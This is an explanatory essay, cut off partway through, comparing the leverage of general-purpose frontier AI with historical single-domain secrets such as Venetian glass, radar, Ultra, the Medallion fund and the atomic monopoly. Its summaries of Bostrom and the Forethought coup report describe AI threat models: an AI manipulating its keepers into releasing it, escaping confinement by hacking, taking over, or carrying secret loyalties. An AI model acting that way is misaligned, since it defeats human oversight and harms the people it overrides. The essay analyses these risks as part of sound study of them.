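# General-purpose AI and single-domain secret technologies as sources of leverage

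## What is being compared, and what would count as leverage?

A secret technology that works gives its holder an advantage over people who lack it. Most of the famous ones were useful in a single field. Radar found aircraft, a trading signal predicted prices, and a recipe made better glass. The most capable AI systems, usually called frontier systems, can do skilled work in many fields, and the companies that build them use new versions in-house before the public can. Such a system might give the people with access an advantage in finance, persuasion, cyber operations, engineering and strategy at once. People disagree about whether it does, and about whether such a broad advantage makes those with access more powerful than the holder of one good secret.

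In the late 15th century, a master glassmaker on Murano, an island near Venice, knew how to make *cristallo*, a glass so clear that it resembled rock crystal. The glassmakers' secrets earned Venice a considerable income, according to Ivan Amato's *Island of Glass* (1997), but the recipe for *cristallo* was no help in a lawsuit or a naval battle. By contrast, an executive at an AI company whose best model nobody outside the company can use can run copies of it on a trading strategy and a rival's network security at the same time.

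Leverage is the ability to change outcomes that others would otherwise decide, relative to what they can do in return. By that definition the glassmaker had very little. The Venetian authorities ordered the city's furnaces to Murano in 1291, officially because of the fire risk, but Amato writes that they also wanted more control over the 3,000 or so glassmakers and their methods. In later years a glassmaker who left without permission risked being killed by professional assassins. Hardly anyone else in Europe could do what he did, but the state could harm him far more than he could harm it, so most of the leverage that came from cristallo belonged to the state.

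Inside an AI company, too, access to a system may not bring control over it. An insider is any executive, employee or official with access to a frontier AI system that the public lacks. An engineer who works with the model every day may have no say over what the company does with it, while a chief executive who rarely uses it has a great deal.

The recipe for cristallo was a single-domain secret, meaning knowledge or equipment kept from rivals that helps its holder mainly in one arena. An arena is a field of contest with its own rules and rivals, such as finance or cyber operations. The executive's model has a general-purpose capability, meaning that one AI system can do skilled work in many unrelated arenas. It is also an unreleased model, which is used inside its developer but not available to the public. Exclusive access exists only when a few people can use a capability that nobody outside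 their group can match, so keeping a model unreleased does not guarantee it. If two companies each have an unreleased model of about the same strength, neither company's insiders have exclusive access.

Glassmakers also needed the right materials to use the recipe. Those in Murano preferred white stones from the Ticino River, because stones from elsewhere tended to tint the glass, and they imported ash from the coasts of Syria and Alexandria. Glassmakers in northern Europe could not compete, partly because the ash from their local plants contained less pure alkali. Stones and ash were complementary inputs, which are the other things needed to get results from a capability. For an AI system, these include money, factories, legal authority, data and trust. The slowest or scarcest of them is the bottleneck, which limits the results however good the model is.

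### Breadth, lead and power

People who argue about AI and power tend to treat three questions as one: whether the model is good at many things, whether the person who holds it is ahead of other people in many things, and whether being ahead in many things amounts to power. Answering yes to one of these doesn't imply a yes to the next.

A model's breadth, meaning its ability to do many things well, is a property of the model, and anyone with access can test it with tasks from medicine, law, programming and other fields. Breadth gives nobody an advantage if everybody can use the same model. A chatbot that anyone can buy might draft better contracts than most lawyers, but if two companies both use it to negotiate with each other, neither gains much of an advantage.

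An insider's lead is the gap between what they can do with the unreleased model and what a rival can do with the best means available, which might be a public model, a team of specialists or software built for the specific job. The same model can give an insider a wide lead in one arena and almost none in another. An AI executive who takes up trading, for example, competes with firms that have their own data, their own algorithms and years of practice, and it is far from obvious how much a better general model helps against them. The term "conversion" refers to how much real advantage a better model gives in a particular arena.

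Power is harder still to infer. Leads in several arenas could reinforce one another, if money from the markets pays for engineering and the engineers use stolen plans to decide what to build. But the leads might not combine, since each arena has its own complementary inputs and a small group has limited time to direct the work. Much depends on fungibility, the degree to which a person can exchange power in one arena for power in another.

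The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly distinguish capability from power, two concepts that they say talk of "intelligence" obscures (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They use the distinction to argue that human labor will not become superfluous even in a world with "superintelligent" AI, and they expect people and organizations to keep most of the control. That control could still be quite concentrated, because it could belong to a handful of executives and their company. The distinction is sound even if the forecast is wrong, because we could know everything a model can do without knowing who gains from it.

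### Bostrom's six superpowers

The idea that one machine might lead in many arenas at once is older than today's systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what an AI far beyond human intelligence could do and how people might control it. He thought a single score would be of little use for such a system, because nobody would know what an AI with an IQ of 6,455 could accomplish. He instead listed six strategically important tasks and said that a system that excels sufficiently at one of them has the corresponding "superpower".

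| Superpower | What the system would do well | What Bostrom thought it could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming and research | Make itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Recruit human helpers, talk its keepers into releasing it, sway states and organizations |
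| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Take over computers and infrastructure, steal money, escape confinement |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | Create military force and surveillance systems, settle space |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that people will pay for | Earn money to buy influence, services and hardware |

Bostrom counted a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization, according to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading-group guide to the chapter. A model that writes good code and good speeches may therefore have none of the six superpowers on his list.

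Bostrom expected the powers to arrive together because a system strong enough at AI research could improve itself and so acquire whatever abilities it lacked, including social skills. He was less sure about systems that couldn't do this. He could imagine one that was hugely productive economically but poor at strategy, or one that was good only at engineering. But he suspected that real engineering requires a wide range of abilities, such as working out what users want and procuring materials.

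In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the machine itself uses these powers to pursue its own goals. Bostrom thought that a project in control of the first superintelligence would probably have a "decisive strategic advantage", his term for superiority great enough to achieve complete world domination, but the human insider who directs the machine is a secondary figure in the chapter.

Bostrom argued from the observation that humans dominate the planet because of a slight mental advantage over other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to this step from intelligence to power. In a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, he replied that a much larger growth in brains had come before humans and had brought no comparable gain in power. Perhaps, he suggested, a supercomputer would be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse. His objection means that the size of a mental advantage is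 a poor guide to the size of the practical one, though it does not refute Bostrom, because at least one increase in intelligence plainly did bring power. A participant in the reading group's discussion added that people 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today but very little of their power, which came later with writing, technology and accumulated knowledge, complementary inputs that humanity took a long time to build up.

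Other participants argued over what a lead in one domain would be worth. One imagined an AI that trades shares so well that it earns its owners trillions of dollars, which they could invest in other ventures, including research on more general AI. Another replied that the world would permanently shut the stock markets rather than let a single actor become that dominant. These forum comments aren't evidence, but they illustrate what matters for leverage, which is whether the winner can spend the gains elsewhere before the losers change the rules.

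### The claim that a few people could hold several powers at once

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar moved the argument from machines to people in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research institute that studies AI strategy. Their concern is that someone might use advanced AI to seize control of a state, even an established democracy. One of the three dangers they describe is exclusive access: a few company executives or government officials might be the only people with superhuman AI help in designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading the public and breaking into computer systems. (The other two, AI workforces that obey one leader and AI systems with secret loyalties, turn on the replacement of human collaborators.)

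Four of Bostrom's superpowers reappear here under slightly different names, and the argument also uses the other two. AI that can do AI research would speed up progress in AI, so superhuman skill in several fields might appear at around the same time, and the leading project could earn trillions of dollars.

The three researchers expect access to the most capable AI to narrow in two ways. Rising costs or a government decision to merge projects could leave few at the frontier, and the first project to automate its own research might pull far ahead. Inside a project, managers would restrict the most dangerous capabilities, and AI would replace human researchers who had needed access for their work. In the extreme case, a single person would command millions of superhuman systems. That person might use them to develop weapons in secret or hack into the armed forces' machines. A politician taking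 a more conventional route might use them to win elections and find weaknesses in the constitution.

The danger in this argument comes from the gap between those with access to AI capabilities and everyone else, much more than from the breadth of those capabilities. The Forethought report concedes that if everyone had the same capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because different actors could keep one another in check. One proposed remedy is therefore to share capabilities with more people. Sharing the model may not be enough, because a few people could still hold most of the computing power it needs to perform at its best.

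Davidson was more guarded about exclusive access in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He thought a head of state could stage a coup with loyal military AI and no special strategic advice, but whether exclusive access would suffice without loyal military AI was "a lot less clear". He said the most obvious use of exclusive access would be to work out how to get loyal AI into the army and the government. Failing that, the plotters would need something like a group of automated factories that could quickly produce weapons far beyond anything the state possessed, and he acknowledged that this route depends on the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligence. So even a leading proponent of the thesis doubts that cognitive advantages in several arenas are enough without control of some physical force. The difficulties are different for an AI company's leaders,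 who in Davidson's view have exclusive access by default but would have to hide any loyalties they built into systems for the military.

The history of general-purpose technologies gives reason to doubt that breadth favors the owner. Economists use the term for technologies, such as electricity, that most industries use and that prompt further invention in those industries. The owners of such technologies have seldom kept the gains, which fits the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that nations benefit most from spreading them widely. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor likewise emphasize the "long causal chain" between better AI and its effects on society, which come only once people deploy it.

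The Forethought thesis also rests on explicit conditions. Its proponents assume AI that surpasses the top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, for the same amount of computation, and that can also do physical work through robots able to replace soldiers and manual laborers. They expect companies to be able to run millions or even billions of copies by 2030, provided that each copy is as efficient as a human brain. They think the risk would be much higher if there were only one leading project, but they do not assume this. They do not claim to know how large AI's advantage over people would be in campaigning, deal-making and strategy. Davidson told AXRP that he expected strategic planning to arrive later than coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and so supply a training signal.

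In April 2025, all of this required capabilities "far beyond those we see today". AI has since advanced, most visibly in mathematics and programming, but it still does not outperform the best people in every field on the list, and robots cannot yet replace soldiers and manual workers in general. Present-day insiders can therefore test only a weaker version of the thesis, in which the leads are smaller and less even, and the people who hold them still need others' cooperation to use them.

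## What did past secrets give their holders, and why did the edge stay in one arena?

The holders of earlier secrets also depended on other people. British radar in 1940 would have been useless without pilots and telephone operators. The most profitable trading strategy on record works only up to a certain amount of money. These secrets gave their holders a real and sometimes enormous advantage in one arena. How much of that advantage carried over to another arena depended on what the secret produced and what the holder had to give up to use it there.

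### Glass from Murano

Much of what the Murano glassmakers knew was never written down. William Gudenrath, a glassblower who has spent 25 years working out their methods, had trouble finding written accounts because of the old restrictions on the trade, according to *Glass expert digs into secrets of historic Venetian process* (2016). The knowledge lay in the workers' skill, so it was hard to steal, but glassmakers who left the island took it with them. Some left despite the threat of death. According to the Museo Correr in Venice, the first recorded departures were in the 16th century, and more followed.

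Venice led the world in glassmaking from the 15th century to the end of the 17th, according to a paper in *Actes du deuxième colloque international de l'association Verre et Histoire*, the proceedings of a 2009 conference on the history of glass. The paper attributes this lead to the quality of the glass, which was even, clear and available in many colors, and to the style of the wares, the skill of the workers and the wide range of products. The recipe for cristallo was therefore only part of Venice's advantage.

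Several things ended Venice's edge in glassmaking. Emigrants from Murano set up glassworks across Europe, and a treatise based on the Venetian tradition was published in Florence in 1612 and later translated into four languages. Competition from Bohemia and Britain did more damage. Glassmakers there didn't need the Venetian recipe because they invented glasses that were clearer, brighter and cheaper to make than cristallo. Even a well-kept secret can't stop a rival from reaching the same result another way. Venice turned to making small mirrors and glass beads in large quantities. Trivellato, in *Guilds, Technology, and Economic Change in Early Modern Venice*, is one of several historians who doubt that craft guilds were as hostile to new techniques as their reputation suggests, so guild resistance may not explain the decline.

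Venice could spend its glass income on warships or bribes, which gave it some leverage in other arenas. But this money bought no more than the same amount earned from spices, so outside the glass market Venice had only the advantages of any other rich buyer.

### Chain Home

A radar transmitter sends out pulses of radio waves, and an aircraft reflects a little of the energy back. The distance to the aircraft is half the echo's delay multiplied by the speed of light. At the start of the Second World War, Britain had a line of radar stations, called Chain Home, along its southern and eastern coasts. They could detect an aircraft flying at 15,000 feet from about 150 miles away, according to Redhead's *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada* (2001).

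Very few people in Britain understood radar. The Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), says that only two or three air force officers did, apart from the civilian scientists at Bawdsey, the research station on the Suffolk coast. But Germany knew that radar existed. It had good radar of its own, and just before the war its signals service sent the airship *Graf Zeppelin* to listen for the British frequencies.

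The Germans failed to understand how the British used radar. From 1936 a small team at Biggin Hill, an airfield south of London, spent up to two years working out how to guide fighters to incoming bombers. The radar stations measured distance well but direction badly, so scientists at Bawdsey devised a "filter room", where staff compared the stations' reports and fixed an aircraft's position at the point where two distance measurements crossed. The filter room then passed the track to the operations rooms that directed the fighters. Every stage took skill, and the scientists found that airmen who had watched the screens for two or three hours a day over six months read them better than they did themselves.

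The head of German air intelligence, Joseph "Beppo" Schmid, left radar out of his July 1940 report on the British air force. In August, after German listeners had picked up controllers talking to pilots, he told commanders that control from the ground tied each squadron to its home station, so a massed attack would meet only light opposition. According to Cox, in *A Comparative Analysis of RAF and Luftwaffe Intelligence*, massed attacks actually gave the defenders more time to gather, because large formations were easier to detect as they assembled and easier to follow. The Germans also bombed the radar stations, but the British kept transmitting from damaged ones that could no longer receive, and the Germans concluded that they were wasting their effort. Cox judged that continued attacks on the stations would have crippled the defense.

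Two estimates suggest how large an edge radar gave Britain. Without early warning, Britain would have had to keep fighters permanently in the air, because no target was more than about 20 minutes' flight from the coast. By removing the need for these patrols, radar made the fighter force worth at least three times its actual number, according to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*. Lancaster University cites an estimate that radar raised the chances of intercepting an enemy aircraft tenfold, and that scientists who studied how to use it doubled them again. The doubling came from better organization with the same equipment. Both estimates are rough, and they measure different things.

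The system still needed aircraft and pilots. British factories built 450 to 500 fighters a month that summer, when German intelligence thought they could build 300 at most. Trained pilots were the bottleneck. The system's telephone lines were another weak point. Fighter Command came closest to defeat in late August and early September, when German raids damaged six of the seven main control airfields in southeast England and cut their communications.

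The simplest reason radar's edge did not spread is that knowing where a bomber is greatly helps a country with fighters but is hardly any use in negotiating a loan. A British commission on awards to inventors later listed four critical contributions of radar to the war: the Battle of Britain, defense against night bombing, the fight against submarines, and accurate bombing of Germany. Even moving between these military uses took new equipment. The Chain Home radar used waves at least 10 meters long, which required tall masts on the ground, while hunting a submarine from the air required a much smaller device.

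### Why Britain gave away the magnetron

The cavity magnetron is a vacuum tube that generates powerful radio waves only a few centimeters long. A heated wire in the middle gives off electrons, and a magnetic field bends their paths so that they circle inside a copper block. As the electrons sweep past cavities cut into the block, they set up electrical oscillations in them, much as air blown across a bottle makes it hum. The size of the cavities determines the wavelength of the radio waves.

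Short waves allow a narrow beam from a small antenna, because the beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. With 10-centimeter waves, a one-meter dish produces a beam of about six degrees. Britain's first airborne sets used 1.5-meter waves and would have needed an antenna 15 meters wide to produce the same beam. With anything smaller, echoes from the ground drowned out the target.

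John Randall and Henry Boot, physicists at the University of Birmingham, sketched their design in an afternoon in November 1939. Their first tube, tested in February 1940, gave 400 watts at a wavelength of 9.8 centimeters. By August, engineers at the General Electric Company's laboratories in north London had a version that produced about 10,000 watts in short pulses.

Redhead lists three predecessors to Randall and Boot's magnetron, though the two men almost certainly didn't know of them. An engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories filed a patent on a magnetron with four cavities in 1934. Two Soviet researchers got about 300 watts at 10 centimeters in 1936–37, and the Japan Radio Company reached 500 watts at the same wavelength by 1939. The Soviet tube seems never to have gone into a radar set. The Japanese later built a tube very like the British one but lacked the magnet material and the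 factories to make many. So at least two other countries had a working device of this kind and got almost nothing from it.

Britain feared ending up in a similar position. Early in 1940 Sir Henry Tizard, the scientist who had overseen much of the work on air defense, proposed telling the United States and Canada about Britain's military inventions in return for help with technology and production. Some of his colleagues hesitated for fear of a leak to German intelligence, as Brittain writes in *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age* (1985). Winston Churchill gave final approval in August, after the fall of France, and Tizard's mission showed the magnetron to American scientists in September. Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, wrote in his diary that it let his country start two years ahead of where it had been, and that Americans were getting "infinitely more from the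 British than we could give them".

Britain showed the Americans the magnetron more than a year before the United States entered the war, hoping for help but without first securing terms. The decision looks less generous given how many more magnetrons North America could produce. Two British companies had made 2,000 by the end of 1941, while factories in the United States and Canada had made well over a million by the end of the war. The Americans spent more than $2 billion on radar. The secret was worth far more in a country that could mass-produce the device, but Britain could not get American factories to make it without giving up exclusive access.

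The cavity magnetron was quick to copy. Bell Laboratories delivered its first five copies within about two months of testing the original. The Germans, who had none, found one in a British bomber shot down near Rotterdam in February 1943, because the charge meant to destroy the radar set had failed to explode. They copied it down to the type number. By then the Allies had spent more than two years building sets around the tube, and they kept their lead in microwave radar.

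The magnetron eventually reached a different arena, and a cheap one now heats the food in every microwave oven. But by the time it got there, it was no longer a secret, and anyone could profit from it.

### Medallion

A secret that produces money directly is a harder test than glass or radar, because it should be the easiest kind to use elsewhere. Renaissance Technologies, an investment firm founded by the mathematician James Simons, has such a secret in its Medallion fund. According to Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), as retold by Whyte (2020) in *Famed Medallion Fund "Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit," Professor Claims*, the fund holds thousands of positions at once, some for moments and others for a week or two. Its programs look for small regularities in prices. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, reportedly told a friend that Medallion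 was right 50.75% of the time.

A simplified calculation shows why that is enough. Suppose each trade independently wins or loses one unit. The average gain per trade is 0.5075 minus 0.4925, or 0.015 units. Over 100 trades, the expected profit is 1.5 units, but chance typically moves the result by about 10, so the edge is too small to notice. Over a million trades, the expected profit is 15,000 units, and chance typically moves the result by only about 1,000. Real trades differ in size, often move together, and cost money to make, so a trader needs very cheap execution to profit from such a thin margin.

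The fund gained an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees from 1988 to 2018, and its trading gains totaled more than $100 billion, according to Zuckerman's book as quoted in Livewire Markets' *How Warren Buffett has trounced "the world's greatest hedge fund manager"*. The finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated that $100 invested at the start and compounded at the fund's returns before fees would have grown to almost $399 million, compared with $1,910 in the US stock market. An investor who correctly predicted each month whether shares would beat government bills, and moved the $100 accordingly, would have ended with $331,288. Cornell found no convincing explanation for the fund's returns. Others whom Whyte interviewed were less puzzled and compared the fund with high-speed trading firms, though none could name a firm that had done as well for as long.

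Nobody could have earned the $399 million, because Medallion has taken no outside money since 1993 and pays out its profits, which keeps it at about $10 billion. It earned more than 29% after fees in every year from 2010 to 2018, so $10 billion with its profits reinvested would have grown to almost $100 billion over that period. The fund probably pays out its profits because its strategy works only with a limited amount of money. A larger fund has to make larger trades, or worse ones, and large trades move prices against the buyer. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, considers keeping the fund small one of the three main reasons for its success. The other two are low trading costs and employees who rarely leave and take the methods with them. Zuckerman adds plentiful borrowed money, better data and more talented staff.

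Renaissance has been unable to extend its best secret to a larger pool of money in the same markets, even with the same computers and many of the same people. Its larger funds, which outsiders can join, use a different strategy from Medallion's. In 2018 Medallion gained 76%, while the two best-known outside funds gained 8.5% and 3.2%. The gap is sometimes narrower. In 2016, a slow year for Medallion, it made 25% after fees and the others made 21.5% and 10.7%, according to Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020). In the first ten months of 2026 the two outside funds returned 12.3% and 22.4%, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*. Those are good results, but other firms achieve them too.

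The profits have been used much more widely than the trading signals. In the 2016 US election, Mercer was among the largest donors to Republican causes and Simons among the largest to Democratic ones. Money from one secret therefore paid for political influence, but on both sides and in competition with donors who had made their fortunes in other ways.

### Stealth aircraft

The United States began developing stealth aircraft in the mid-1970s to evade radar. The echo from an aircraft weakens with the fourth power of its distance, because the waves spread out on the way there and again on the way back. So to cut the distance at which Soviet radar could detect a plane by a factor of 10, engineers had to make its echo 10,000 times weaker. They did this mainly by shaping the aircraft and partly by using materials that absorb radio waves. The F-117 flew against Iraq's radar-guided defenses in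 1991 without a loss, as Westwick writes in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (2021).

Stealth aircraft were hard to build even for those who knew the principle. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had openly published an important part of the theory, and the Soviet Union learned of the American program by 1975, partly by reading the aviation press. The main difficulty was manufacturing, because machinists had to shape panels to extremely fine tolerances and handle radar-absorbing materials that changed with the humidity. The technology had no commercial use, so its owner could sell little besides the aircraft.

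Secrecy also limited the use of stealth as leverage. A government can win a battle with a weapon nobody knows about, but it has to reveal something about the weapon to frighten or bargain with anyone. President Reagan's science adviser said "there's no deterrence in a black program," meaning a project whose existence is secret. The Pentagon revealed in 1980 that stealth existed but kept the details secret.

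### Codebreaking in several theaters of war

Ultra is a better candidate for a secret that worked in many places. It was the Allied name for intelligence from high-grade enemy ciphers, especially those the Germans produced with Enigma machines. The German army, navy and air force all used versions of Enigma, so the skills British codebreakers at Bletchley Park developed against one service helped with the others. Their work contributed to the campaigns in the Atlantic, North Africa and Normandy.

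Success against one German service's codes did not guarantee success against another's, because each service had its own keys and habits. In February 1942 the navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines that its Atlantic submarines used, and Bletchley could not read that traffic for most of the year, though it was still reading the air force's.

Cox describes in detail what Enigma did for Sir Hugh Dowding, who led the British fighters in 1940. It was excellent for estimating German strength. In June, British air intelligence believed that Germany had 5,000 front-line aircraft and could drop 4,800 tons of bombs a day. The real number of aircraft was about 2,000, and Enigma helped the analysts cut their estimate of the daily bomb load to 1,800 tons. Enigma was much weaker on German intentions. The Germans seldom sent major decisions by radio, so Dowding had to infer changes of strategy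 from what their aircraft did. Decrypts sometimes gave the time and target of a raid, but they often arrived too late or missed a last-minute change.

Secrecy and poor organization reduced the value of the Enigma material further. It went to a section that studied the long-term strength of the German air force and had no staff for urgent intelligence, while another group handled the simpler radio traffic that showed what aircraft were doing at that moment. Dowding may not even have known what he was being given. Frederick Winterbotham, a participant, remembered telling him in early August 1940, but in a minute dated October 16, Churchill asked that Dowding be let in on the secret. Cox considers the minute more reliable. If the minute is right, Dowding fought almost the whole battle without knowing what the source was, though he had the greatest need to judge it.

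Every use of Ultra also risked alerting the Germans, who might change their ciphers if they noticed that Allied ships kept turning up in the right place. Commanders were therefore supposed to have another plausible source for the information before they acted on it. In the Mediterranean, the British sent aircraft to "discover" convoys whose routes they already knew, so that the convoy crews would see a plane before the attack.

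Ultra differs most from a narrower secret in the risk of each use, because the more arenas a secret serves, the more its holder can lose by exposing it in any one of them. A careless attack on a convoy near Libya could have deprived the Allies of intelligence on submarines in the Atlantic. Britain couldn't bargain with Ultra, since telling the Germans that it was reading their messages would have ended its access to them. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later led the writing of the official history of British intelligence, estimated that the war would have lasted two to four years longer without Ultra. Nobody can test that estimate, but even if it was far too high, Ultra had a very large effect, entirely through what armies and navies did with the information.

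### The American atomic monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. The bomb's existence was public, and only the means of making it were secret. If overwhelming superiority in one area could be turned into general influence, those four years should show it.

The US nuclear advantage was smaller than most people believed at the time. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), the US had nine atomic bombs in July 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in July 1948. None was ready for use. Assembling one took 39 people more than two days, and in 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them. The bottleneck was production and delivery, as with the magnetron. The small size of the arsenal was also one of the government's most closely guarded secrets.

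American leaders hoped the bomb would bring diplomatic gains. Gar Alperovitz argued in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) that these hopes influenced even the decision to bomb Japan, though many historians think he overstated the case. Historians disagree less about the results. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, went to a conference in London in September 1945 expecting the bomb to make the Soviet side easier to deal with. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, joked about it and gave way on nothing important, and the meeting ended without agreement. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, under which the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union also tightened its control over Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it blocked the land routes to West Berlin. President Truman responded by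 sending bombers to Britain that looked like the atomic kind but lacked the necessary modifications. The blockade ended 11 months later, after an airlift had kept the city supplied. Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* (1980) presents the monopoly largely as a story of disappointed expectations.

David Holloway, who used Soviet sources for *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), found that the American atomic monopoly probably made Stalin more careful about using force, because he did not want a war. It also made him less willing to compromise, because he did not want to look intimidated. In public he said that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. The monopoly may therefore have restrained the Soviets at Berlin, where they did not shoot down the transport planes, while making them more stubborn in negotiations. Without better evidence that Stalin ever intended to invade Western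 Europe, we cannot know whether the bomb also prevented an invasion.

The Soviet Union could also threaten Western Europe with its army. In May 1949 a US military committee under General Hubert Harmon concluded that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of the country's industrial capacity. The committee thought the attack would not by itself force a surrender and would do little to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. Leverage depends on what others can do in return, so the United States had a much less one-sided advantage than its monopoly on the bomb might suggest.

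Four years and one opponent are not much to generalize from. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied 210 military threats, made between 1918 and 2001, that demanded another state change its behavior. Threats from states with nuclear weapons were no more likely to succeed than threats from states without them. States choose when to make threats, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of nuclear weapons, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a supreme weapon makes its owner persuasive in general.

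### Baldwin and Art on whether power carries over

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether power is fungible, that is, whether a resource useful in one setting can be used in another. In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), David Baldwin objected to calling a country powerful without saying over whom and in what matter. He called the people affected the "domain" of power and the matter at issue its "scope"; scope is closer to what we mean by an arena. A resource that is decisive in one setting may be worthless in another. Baldwin thought nobody could determine a country's power by adding up its resources, just as nobody can judge a hand of cards without knowing which game is being played.

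He contrasted power with money, which people accept almost anywhere and can measure on a single scale. Political resources have no such common currency. He pointed out that an aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs can be worse than useless when a mission requires conventional ones. The United States faced this problem in January 1968, when North Korea seized the spy ship *Pueblo*. American fighters stationed in South Korea were equipped for nuclear missions and could not help in time.

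Robert Art defended the wider usefulness of force in *American Foreign Policy and the Fungibility of Force* (1996). He accepted that force is less fungible than wealth but thought Baldwin had underrated it, and he described two ways military power affects other arenas. One is spillover. American protection during the Cold War gave Western European governments the security to open their economies to one another, a result that did not depend on any particular threat. The other is linkage, where a government ties an issue on which it is strong to one on which it is weak. The United States used its troops in this way to gain support for the dollar in 1967, when it was considering withdrawals and the West German central bank promised in writing not to exchange its dollars for American gold.

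Baldwin replied in *Force, Fungibility, and Influence* (1999) that effects of this kind don't show that force carries over to other areas better than other instruments do. Showing that would require comparing what force achieves outside war, and what it takes to achieve it, with what money or diplomacy achieves there. This seems right, and Art's examples also depend on unusual conditions. West Germany could not easily get protection from anyone else, and the link between troops and gold was believable because the United States could withdraw its troops. A threat to use atomic bombs in a dispute over Poland's border was much harder to believe.

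Linkage also requires the other side to know about the strength, which rules it out for Ultra and for stealth before 1980. This helps explain why secret technologies are less useful than armies as leverage in other arenas. Some holders did benefit elsewhere by exchanging their secret for something else. Venice and Renaissance used theirs to make money, which can be spent in any arena but gives no advantage over an equally rich rival. Britain traded the magnetron for American production and lost its monopoly. None of these holders could expect the secret itself to give them the lead in a second, unrelated arena. The holder of a general AI system might not need such an exchange, but would still need the second arena's complementary inputs.

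### What is missing from the sample

All of these cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample of secrets. Most secret projects presumably fail, and people rarely write about an alloy that cracked or a trading program that lost money. The Soviet and Japanese magnetrons are rare examples of documented failures. Leaving out the failures makes the typical secret look more valuable than it is, and it may also hide how often projects failed because of the complementary inputs rather than the idea.

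The record also omits secrets that worked and never came out, which biases it in the opposite direction. The British government kept Ultra from the public until 1974, and histories of the war written before then credited commanders with decisions that rested on decrypts. Medallion's full record became public only with Zuckerman's book, three decades after the fund began. Anyone who used a secret in several arenas at once would also have concealed the common source, and historians would see only a lucky person or state.

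The selection of cases has a further bias that better archives would not fix. A technology useful in many fields is hard to keep secret because it has many users. The technologies that stayed secret for long therefore tend to be narrow, while broad ones such as electricity are recorded as general-purpose technologies. This selection effect may partly explain why the edge from a secret usually seems to stay in one arena.

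## Does the leading AI model lead in many domains at once?

The cavity magnetron improved radar, and nobody expected it to help with codebreaking too. With AI, many people assume that the company with the best model for programming also has the best one for law, biology and planning. An insider can lead in several arenas at once only if that assumption is at least roughly true. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, debated the underlying question years before it could be tested on modern chatbots.

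### Hanson and Yudkowsky on general ability

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts in 2008 and debated live in 2011. In the live debate, Yudkowsky argued for and Hanson against the motion that the first to set off an "intelligence explosion" would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry had.

In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson wrote that the key issue was how many powerful insights into thinking in general, rather than thinking about particular topics, remained undiscovered. If there were many, a team that found one could build a system that searched for the next faster than all its rivals together. After a few rounds, the system might know almost nothing but learn so well that it overtook the rest of the world in weeks. If such insights were rare, the only way to get better at everything would be to improve at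 one thing after another, which is too much work for a single team. Hanson thought they were rare. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, he thinks the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general.

Yudkowsky drew his evidence largely from people. Those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists describe as a common factor in IQ. He also cited humans' complete dominance over chimpanzees, their close relatives, and the progress that the invention of science brought to many unrelated fields. Hanson answered that the common factor might come from brain chemistry, or from abilities that help one another, without any special design in the brains of clever people. He argued that humans outdid chimpanzees by accumulating insights through culture, and that science needed a large enough community. He added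 that most of the value in innovation comes from many small improvements, and that most AI successes came when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously.

Today's language models do not fit either account neatly. Developers train one network, mostly on text, and the same network then writes code, contracts and lecture notes. In a discussion of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an online comparison of the two men's predictions, a reader objected that on Hanson's view deep learning should not have worked at all, because each skill would have needed its own custom engineering. The objection is fair, but Hanson also expected future systems to owe their breadth mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources", which is a good description of how developers built today's models. He may have been right about where ability comes from but wrong about whether it would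 all end up in one system. For leverage, having the skills in one system matters more than where they came from, because anyone with access to that system gets all of them.

### How closely benchmark scores move together

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score AI models. If ability is general, models that do well on one benchmark should do well on the rest. To check this, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, ranked models by their scores on pairs of benchmarks and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. So a model's rank on one benchmark is almost as good a guide to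 its rank on a benchmark in a different category as to its rank on another in the same category.

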